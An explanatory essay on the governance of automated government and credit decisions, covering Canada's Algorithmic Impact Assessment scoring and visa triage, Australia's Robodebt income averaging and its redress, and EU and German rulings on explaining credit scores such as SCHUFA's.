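The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has risk questions about what could go wrong and mitigation questions about how the department manages those risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, sets out how many points each part of the questionnaire is worth.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
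|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 65 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **75** |

The risk points, as a percentage of 169, determine the level. A score of up to 25% means Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% Level II (moderate), up to 75% Level III (high), and anything higher Level IV (very high).

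Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which makes it Level III. If the department has earned at least 60 of the 75 mitigation points (80%), it deducts 15% from the risk score. The 90 points become 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. The same deduction would move any system with a risk score from 87 to 99 down to Level II.

A department with 59 mitigation points gets no deduction, while one with 60 gets the same deduction as one with 75. A department just below the threshold therefore has a strong incentive to find one more point, but the score gives a department that has reached it no reason to do more.

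The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted, how it checks its data for quality and bias, whether it keeps an audit trail, how people can challenge a decision and how it protects their privacy. Most of this is evidence about process. It seems a department could earn the deduction without showing how often its system makes mistakes or which groups those mistakes affect.

Once a department knows a system's impact level, the directive requires further measures, such as peer review. Carrying them out does not lower the level, even if they reduce the risk, because only a new assessment with updated information can change it. However, departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The guidance does not appear to stop a system from starting at Level III, collecting mitigation points between the two assessments, and launching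 at Level II, where some of the safeguards planned for it no longer apply.

The instruction for unknown answers is also questionable. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it is incautious for risk questions, because a department that never investigated a risk gets the same score as one that investigated and found it low.

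### Where reversibility comes in

Reversibility is how far an organisation can undo a decision and its effects on a person. The 2023 text of the directive described each level by the reversibility and duration of its effects. The effects of Level I decisions would often be "reversible and brief", and those of Level II "likely reversible and short-term". Level III effects could be difficult to reverse and ongoing, while Level IV effects would often be "irreversible and perpetual". The October 2025 guidance defines the levels only by the size of the impact. The questionnaire still covers reversibility and duration, alongside people's rights, health and economic interests, the system's context, and the data it uses.

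Considering more than reversibility makes sense, because a department can expose someone's medical records while making a decision that is easy to correct. But adding up points allows low scores elsewhere to offset a permanent harm. The 20 impact questions, at least one of which covers reversibility, are worth at most 52 points in total. A system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would reach 31%, which is only Level II. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but severe and irreversible effects alone cannot put a system in the upper levels. A stricter scheme could require a human to make the final decision whenever the effects are hard to reverse, whatever the total score.

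Reversibility also depends on how an organisation designs the process around a decision. Suppose a benefits office uses software to detect possible overpayments. If the office keeps paying until an official has checked the case, a false alarm does the claimant little harm. If it stops payment immediately, it can later pay what it owes, but by then the claimant may have lost their home. The office also needs records of which software version and data produced each decision, or it may not be able to find everyone affected by a fault. Reversing many decisions is also a major undertaking, as the Australian government found with the welfare debts from its Robodebt scheme.

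### What changes from level to level

The table shows the main differences in the 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Individual explanation with any denial | Individual explanation with any denial | Individual explanation with any denial |
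| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The step from Level II to Level III matters most for human oversight, and the 15% deduction can move a system back to Level II. In the example with 90 risk points, the deduction would allow the system to make final decisions alone. The step from Level I to Level II matters most for explanations, because from Level II upwards people automatically receive an explanation when the department denies them a benefit or service. This is more generous than the EU's Article 86, which requires the person to ask.

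The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed giving people notice at Level I too. An explanation of a denial would have to describe the main factors behind the system's output, such as the weights it gave them, and how officers used that output. Departments would have to record complaints and staff overrides of the system, and use these records to correct problems. These records would provide evidence that the 2023 text did not require, although a low number of overrides would be as ambiguous as the recruiter's log in the earlier hiring example.

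The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary, *Progress on AI in government*, says the changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, and improved testing and monitoring. According to the October 2025 guidance, human involvement and the type of peer review still depend on the system's impact level, though details in the table may have changed.

### The visa triage system

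The federal department Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from people outside Canada. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published assessment and the peer review of the model with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether these applicants are admissible to Canada and can reconsider their eligibility. The system cannot refuse anyone. In its assessment, the department put the system at Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automates only positive findings.

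In one respect this is a good example of designing for reversibility, because the automated step can only find in the applicant's favour and an officer can correct a mistake before issuing the visa. A system that automatically refused people would leave them to discover and challenge its mistakes from abroad.

Officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis. This should protect them from automation bias, since they can't defer to a recommendation they never receive. The protection may be incomplete, because an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility can presumably infer that the system did not approve that person automatically. Not knowing how the system sorts applications also makes it harder for officers to notice when it sorts them badly.

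The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, carried out the peer review. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of branching questions. The reviewers praised its transparency, called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear", and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also recommended experimenting with more complex models, including neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The department gave this reason in its published reply, which shows that a principle affected a design choice. Evidence of this kind was hard to find at AstraZeneca.

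Still, the review mainly examined how the department built the model, not how officers made decisions. The published assessment states that the algorithm is not difficult to interpret or explain, but gives outsiders limited detail on which information about applicants the model uses, how it defines complexity, or how the sorting affects the outcome. It describes tests for bias but repeatedly notes that the supporting documents are not public. The assessment lacks detail partly because only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

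### What applicants wrote about

In September 2025, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic into 42 clusters, then analysed in depth the three that were specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. These clusters covered reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. By comparing the posts with the official documents, the researchers identified three "asymmetries", or mismatches between the department's account of the system and applicants' experience of it.

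An *epistemic* asymmetry exists because the department and its reviewers can inspect the decision tree, while applicants have to guess what counts. One person wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars in funds. The refusal letter said that the friend's finances were insufficient for the purpose of the trip. Other users answered similar questions with advice from their own cases, such as showing proof of property or a letter from an employer. This advice may be wrong and helps people with unusual circumstances least.

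The *jurisdictional* asymmetry concerns where applicants come from and where they apply. The official documents describe one procedure for everyone, but people on Reddit wondered whether their nationality or an American visa would affect their chances. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with a spouse and children, and how much money to show. The assessment mentions bias testing for gender but, according to Das and colleagues, does not substantially address nationality or wealth.

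The researchers call the third mismatch *temporal-relational* because waiting affects people's relationships and plans. One user reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents' support for the birth in November, but the department had refused their earlier applications.

These posts cannot establish that the triage system caused anyone's refusal or delay. Officers made the refusals, and applicants rarely described dealing with an algorithm. Delays can also come from document checks or the number of applications, and applicants might even have waited longer without the system. People whose visas arrived quickly had less reason to post, and the researchers do not treat the posts as representative.

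The criticism of how the department counts harm is more persuasive, because it does not depend on what caused a particular delay. The assessment treats refusals as reversible, which may be true in law, but a later approval can't undo the harm to an applicant who has already missed a wedding. While an application is still waiting, there is no decision to reverse. Since the system exists to change how quickly officers deal with applications, waiting times should be central to any account of its impact.

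Routine applications also gain most from the speed of automatic approval, while people with complicated cases may gain little. Neither the official documents nor the Reddit posts show whether those people now wait longer. The department could answer this by publishing waiting times from before and after it introduced the system, broken down by complexity and country.

Chinook, an Excel-based tool that the immigration department has used since 2018, has attracted more public controversy. It summarises visa files so that officers can process them faster. Immigration lawyers worried that officers relied on the summaries and produced generic refusals. The department maintains that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. Neither point would exempt it under the Secretariat's guide to the directive's scope, because a system that summarises information for an officer can be in scope even if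 it doesn't use AI. Chinook might be exempt because of its age, unless the department has significantly changed it since April 2020.

### Self-assessment and publication

Canada's approach has two advantages over the EU's rules for most high-risk systems. First, anyone can read the assessment before the system goes into use, whereas the EU's instructions for use need only go to the deployer. Outsiders such as Das and colleagues can therefore find out what a department claimed and dispute it, which they can't do when an audit stays inside a company. Second, the impact levels let a department put less effort into assessing a minor tool than one that could do serious harm.

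Departments score themselves, and they have an interest in a low score because a lower level means fewer duties and sometimes an easier approval. They must provide documentary evidence for their answers on request, which is some deterrent. Peer review is another check, though the department selects its own reviewers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The 2023 text required reviewers to examine the system but not the impact assessment. The 2024 proposals would add the assessment and its supporting documents, which is a better check on self-scoring. But Level I requires no peer review, so reviewers would still not see the assessment of a system that a department had scored at that level.

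Enforcement is another weakness. Mabkhout argues that government directives lack truly binding legal status, and uses this one as an example. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board decides the consequences of a breach, so a visa applicant cannot assume that a court would enforce the questionnaire.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. An earlier version of the questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how officials repeatedly revised the criteria and the scoring. Two systems rated Level II may therefore have been assessed using quite different questions.

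When the Secretariat consulted people about the directive in 2022, they asked for a public register of automated decision systems and for better impact assessments that were easier to find. The government published its first AI register in November 2025, using existing sources, including impact assessments and freedom of information requests. It describes the register as an early version with basic features.

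*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions. It found that institutions used 86% of them internally, to improve efficiency. Entries give details such as a system's purpose, users, developer, capabilities and data sources. The paper argues that the register presents AI systems as reliable tools and obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty they require. It concludes that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see a system without being able to challenge what it does.

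The researchers studied only the register's descriptions of the systems, so an institution may have safeguards that its entries don't mention. It would also be unfair to expect an inventory to replace a full assessment. The register does tell people that a system exists and which department to ask about it, which they might not have known before. To contest a delay, a visa applicant would also need to know how the model had classified the application, why, and how long similar applications had taken.

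## Robodebt: undoing automated decisions after the fact

Australia's government introduced the Robodebt scheme in July 2015 to claim back welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software applied a fixed arithmetical rule and involved no machine learning. Since stopping the scheme in November 2019, the government has had to cancel debts and return money for hundreds of thousands of people, and seven years later many of them are still waiting for compensation. On a questionnaire like Canada's, a debt demand may still look easy to reverse, because the government can cancel the debt and return the money.

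### How averaging created debts

The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so recipients reported their income every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. The tax office had a separate record of what each employer had paid the person, often as a total for the financial year. If the two records differed, the software sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the figure, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit from these assumed earnings and treated any excess payment as a debt.

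Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, for a total of A$26,000 that year. The worker reports this accurately and receives benefits only in the fortnights without work. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Averaging spreads the income evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$100. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$5,200 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the worker receives a demand for A$5,720 despite owing nothing.

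The tax data in this example are accurate and the division is correct. The mistake is to assume that the worker earned the same amount every fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year. It would also have worked here if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to state the financial year.

The decision was easy to explain. "We divided your annual pay by 26" would be a complete and faithful explanation, but the decision was still wrong. The worker did not earn A$1,000 in those fortnights, and the decision was also wrong in law because legislation tied benefits to actual fortnightly income. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court declared such decisions invalid where officials relied only on averaged tax data and had no evidence of a steady income. Some people probably did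 owe Centrelink money, but averaging could not distinguish them from the worker in the example.

### How the government removed the human checks

A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes the earlier process that the government changed. Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years, but they treated a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, required employers to provide detailed pay records.

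Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the tax office's figure. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months, and some employers had since closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Some people never saw a letter because they had moved or no longer checked their Centrelink account. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect to raise most debts without hearing from the person concerned.

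The online system opened fully in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a worker who could have spotted the mistake at once had nothing to check. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during this phase.

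*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes the scheme as little more than an existing process without the human investigation. That seems right. The older process could also start from a misleading mismatch, but an officer had to find evidence before claiming a debt, whereas Robodebt treated a person's failure to respond as evidence.

### Why warnings did not stop it

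Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the responsible minister signed a document noting that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said that no new legislation was needed. It also said that the way officials calculated payments would not change, which was false according to the Royal Commission.

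By January 2017 newspapers were reporting that many people had been given demonstrably wrong debts, and welfare organisations had explained the problem with averaging to the government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and in April 2017 reported technical faults but concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The department had contributed heavily to the report, and officials had given the Ombudsman an untrue account of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Although the review was external, it gave the public false assurance because the Ombudsman relied on the department's account and left out doubts about whether the law allowed averaging.

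People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could remake officials' decisions, but only about one in 2,000 of the faulty decisions reached it. Murphy counted about 29 rulings against averaging by the end of May 2017. Carney puts the eventual total at around 210 and notes that the government appealed none of them. A government appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that applied to everyone. Instead, the department corrected each individual case and kept using averaging. Other recipients could not learn from the first-level rulings because they were unpublished.

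In August 2018, an outside law firm gave the government draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the government never asked for a final version. It changed its position only after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had confirmed in September 2019 that averaged data alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019, it announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

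Given these failures, an explanation in each letter would probably not have been enough. It would have helped people to appeal, but senior officials already knew how the calculation worked and had advice that it was probably unlawful.

### Stopping, finding, repaying and compensating

After stopping the calculation, the government still had to return money. It announced refunds in May 2020 and began paying them that July. The main figures below come from the Federal Court's 2021 and 2026 judgments and a news report on the second settlement.

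| Item | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Part of those debts that the government had collected | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | A$112 million | About 394,000 |
| Second settlement, agreed in 2025 and approved in 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million | About 125,000 registered |

Other sources give different figures. The Royal Commission's overview reports A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts, and Carney counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people.

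Finding everyone affected was difficult because the department had not labelled Robodebt cases. Carney recounts that staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings to identify the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission. Doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible, so nobody knows how many people complained to the department and lost. The lawyers in the class action against the government realised only in about June 2020 that it included several kinds of case. Some debts were based on averaging, some began that way before officials recalculated them from payslips, and others were based on payslips from the start. The government had to sort people into these groups, and the accounting firm KPMG had to verify the results.

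The government cancelled in full any debt that was still based even partly on income averaging, instead of recalculating it. Some people probably kept money they had not been entitled to, but recalculating would have meant asking for old payslips again, repeating much of the original burden.

The government repaid people comparatively quickly, and had already refunded A$707.9 million by the first settlement in November 2020. That settlement therefore mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money, using a simple interest formula. People who had received a false demand but not paid it got nothing. Murphy thought the claims for distress were weak, and saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

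The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two recipients used them to challenge the settlement, and the government agreed to a new one in September 2025 without admitting liability. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the new settlement in June 2026 and set aside the orders approving the first. The judge thought the case that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully was even stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems had become apparent.

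Of the A$548.5 million, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million is for administering it and up to A$13.5 million is for legal costs. The company that funded the legal challenge receives A$35 million of the compensation money. People from whom the government collected an invalid debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. People who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with payments limited to A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

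Unlike in 2021, people had to register. The New Daily (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants, far fewer than the 433,000 people who received unlawful demands. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were the least likely to realise they needed to register. Another complained that people who couldn't afford a doctor at the time now needed proof of their illness. The court did not think these objections justified rejecting the settlement, and some proof is hard to avoid when claims differ so much. Still, the government has again left people to respond to a notice and find old documents. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026), fixed payments should arrive by March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, almost 13 years after the scheme began.

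The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This seems to be the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If so, about A$1 billion of it is money the government never collected and had no right to claim.

The Dutch government faced a similar task after its tax authority wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. It offered each recognised victim a flat €30,000, with individual assessment for those who had lost more. A flat payment helps people sooner and spares them from proving every loss, but it gives the same amount to people with very different losses. The individual assessments also took years. Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester, a legal scholar who has studied the Dutch scandal and lists complicated redress procedures and a lack of legal aid among the reasons accountability fails in automated welfare systems.

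Payments could not undo all the harm. Recipients told the court in 2021 about hardship, anxiety and the shame of being treated as welfare cheats. Many deaths connected to the debts have been documented, according to Beach. The new settlement lets bereaved relatives claim for psychiatric illness. The judge called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing".

### What reversal requires in advance

Much of what the Australian government lacked in 2020 was information that it could have recorded when it raised each debt.

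Robodebt went through several versions, and early on the online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. This made it especially important to record the rule and data behind each debt. A label on each debt that used averaging would have let staff list the affected people with a database search. If the agency had also kept the reported fortnightly earnings, it could have recalculated many debts without contacting anyone.

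The agency also needs to link each decision to its consequences. A false debt could lead to a penalty, deductions from current benefits, a seized tax refund and a referral to a debt collector. Setting the balance to zero in Centrelink's records does not correct the debt collector's file or refund the penalty. Someone has to trace each effect, which is much easier if the system recorded it at the time.

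Someone must have the power to suspend the system, and a duty to consider using it when specified events occur. A tribunal ruling that rejects the rule itself, not just its application to one person, is an obvious trigger. Under Robodebt, dozens of such rulings led only to individual corrections. But suspension is feasible. According to Carney, the government paused recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly after a 2024 ruling about how officials had assigned people's income to fortnights.

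The agency should also delay enforcement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia generally not pursue a debt while the person disputes it. That recommendation would not have protected people who never received the letter. A stronger rule would forbid the agency from collecting a debt until it has reached the person or obtained evidence of their actual earnings.

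The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so admitting the mistake meant giving up savings it had already announced. If an agency had to keep the money it collected in reserve until people had a fair chance to challenge their debts, it could pay refunds quickly and would have less reason to defend a faulty system. The reserve would also have to cover interest and administration.

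### Australian law in 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025 and did not return to the subject until July 2026. It had not enacted one when Carney wrote later that year.

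The government has made narrower changes. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They do not have to explain how the programs work. The government could also keep the details of a future scheme in Cabinet documents, which remain exempt from freedom of information requests because it rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the exemption.

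A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in 2024. It can publish important first-level rulings and refer problems that affect many people to ministers, departments and an advisory council. Departments then have three months to report what they have done, but the law doesn't guarantee that they will fix anything. Appeals also proceed one case at a time, and few people appeal. Carney concludes that people with individual complaints are now fairly well protected, but that the reforms do much less about faults that affect everyone at once.

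Another failure has already occurred. The employment department found that its automated system for cancelling unemployment payments had not complied with legislation since April 2022. The department belatedly paused the cancellations itself. The new tribunal had neither detected the problem nor referred it to anyone.

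## Credit scores in Austria and Germany: what an explanation must contain

Robodebt's notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debts. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman known in court papers as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

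In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recounts how Austria's data protection authority ordered the credit agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but lost in court in October 2019. It then told her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, thought the agency had already done enough. The legal right to "meaningful information" was proving about as hard to check as a promise to be "explainable". CK went to a Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what an explanation has to contain. The CJEU answered in February 2025, when she had held an enforceable decision for more than five years.

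### When a score counts as a decision

The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

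Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. Unlike Article 86 of the AI Act, it applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk AI.

*Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025), a law professor's account of German credit scoring, describes how credit scores used to go unexplained despite these rules. A bank would refuse a loan because of a score but could not explain it, since a credit agency had calculated it. The agency would then argue that it owed no explanation under Article 15(1)(h) because it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision.

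The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA, a private company, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). According to the law firm Noerr's summary, the court ruled that creating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company's decision "draws strongly" on it.

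How strongly a decision depends on the score is a question of fact. If a phone company refuses everyone below a certain score, the score effectively decides the outcome. If a bank employee also considers salary and savings, and regularly lends to people with low scores, it probably does not. SCHUFA says its rating "should not be a knock-out criterion", according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, but it does not control how its customers use the rating.

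### What the Court required, and what the expert wanted

In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't know what led to it.

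An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But an agency cannot refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated.

The Vienna court had appointed an expert, whose list of minimum information was much more demanding.

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | What the CJEU said |
|---|---|
| The personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | She must be able to understand which data the agency used |
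| The mathematical formula | Not sufficient by itself, and full disclosure is not necessarily required |
| The value she received for each factor | No specific requirement |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | No specific requirement, but saying how different data would have changed the result may suffice |
| A list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Other people's data must go to an authority or court, which decides what she may see |

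The expert's list would let someone with enough time recalculate the score. The CJEU cared more that an ordinary phone customer could understand the explanation. An agency could meet both aims by attaching the formula and values to a short summary, but the ruling does not give customers a general right to that attachment.

For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the agency might have told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then have corrected a wrong moving date, or argued that a recent move was a poor reason to refuse a €10 contract.

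However, the agency would choose which counterfactual to give her. If the software would also have accepted an otherwise identical man, the statement about her address would be true but leave out something more important. The ruling refers to variation in the data "taken into account", which could mean all of it, but it does not say how many changes an agency must report or how to select them.

The CJEU was firmer on trade secrets, ruling out a blanket exclusion of access to them. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and Blasek notes that Germany's highest civil court protected SCHUFA's formula, weights and comparison groups as trade secrets in 2014. Under the CJEU's ruling, an agency that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the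 interests in that case.

### Can the person tell whether the explanation is true?

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information CK received was false. It worried that if people could not verify an explanation, an agency could give them an incorrect one and the right would be useless. It therefore asked whether the information had to be detailed enough for CK to check whether the decision was really based on it.

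The CJEU requires an explanation of what the agency "actually applied", so an unfaithful explanation breaks the law, but the person may be unable to detect it. The Court pointed to some ways of checking. CK can use the general right of access to see the personal data held about her. If the agency gave her one profile and sent the phone company another, she is entitled to the second as well, and the agency must explain why the results differ.

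This helps CK because she could point to an obvious contradiction between her very good score and the refusal. Someone who receives a false but plausible explanation has no reason to ask for a second profile, so only an authority or court is likely to discover the problem. The GDPR lets authorities demand all the information they need, so they could recalculate a sample of past scores and compare them with the explanations people received. But the ruling doesn't require them to do this routinely.

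### Enforcement

The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the SCHUFA case to the CJEU, later ruled that SCHUFA had to explain a score of 85.96%. The score needs explaining because it signalled a clearly raised risk on SCHUFA's old percentage scale, even though it looks like a good mark.

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give adequate reasons to applicants who asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit standing. An Austrian order against the credit agency KSV1870 also concerned automated scoring. These cases give companies a reason to answer such requests, but a fine for an inadequate answer does little to show whether other companies' answers are true.

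In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four cases in which people wanted more information about their SCHUFA scores. It set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden for rehearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) explains that the deciding question is whether a company's decision about a contract depends heavily on the score. SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, but Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that the court also made it easier for consumers to prove their case. Consumers need that help because rejected customers rarely know how a bank used their score.

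Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing these judgments as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing its old model. The warning seems fair, because if the right to an explanation begins only when a company has relied heavily on a score, it comes too late for someone who wants to find a mistake before applying for a loan.

A new German law, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, partly fills this gap. Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026). The law is the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, but vzbv questions whether it will reliably cover every external credit score.

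The EU may loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. People could still demand human intervention and contest the result. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change before it takes effect.

### SCHUFA's points table

SCHUFA responded by simplifying its model. According to Blasek, it had previously calculated six industry scores from more than 250 criteria. Including models for specific transactions and individual customers, it had more than 50 scores. People who requested their data saw a "basic score", a weighted average. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, told heise online that this score "does not actually play a role" in decisions. For years, people were therefore in a position rather like CK's, because the score they saw was not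 the one companies used.

The new score adds up points for twelve criteria to give a total between 100 and 999. It started on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA says that people and companies now see the same score, and calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". The table shows five of the criteria, as SCHUFA describes them.

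| Criterion | Points | Who gets the fewest | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | People who have just settled a default | People with no default |
| Inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | Three or more | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | Four or more | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Less than seven months | 20 years or more |
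| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Less than three months | 20 years or more |

Someone who would otherwise have the full 999 points might leave a phone bill unpaid. Companies can report a default if, among other conditions, the person has not disputed the bill and has ignored at least two written reminders. While the bill remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies only that there is at least one open default. Once the person pays, they get 100 points for this criterion instead of 264, so their score is 835. After a year they get 135 points, for a score of 870, and after two years 152 points, for a score of 887. SCHUFA deletes the record three years after payment, and the score returns to 999 if nothing else has changed.

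Anyone can redo this calculation. It also shows that the score would be 164 points higher without the newly settled default, which is the kind of counterfactual the CJEU had in mind. The explanation is faithful because SCHUFA produces the score by adding the points.

The table provides most of what the expert wanted for CK, including the formula, the value for each factor and the ranges that receive the same value. This weakens the claim that a credit agency cannot reveal these details and stay in business, although SCHUFA revealed them for a new model, not for the old one it had kept secret.

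But the table explains the score, not the bank's decision. A customer with 835 points cannot tell from it whether a bank requires 800 or 850 points, or how the bank takes income into account.

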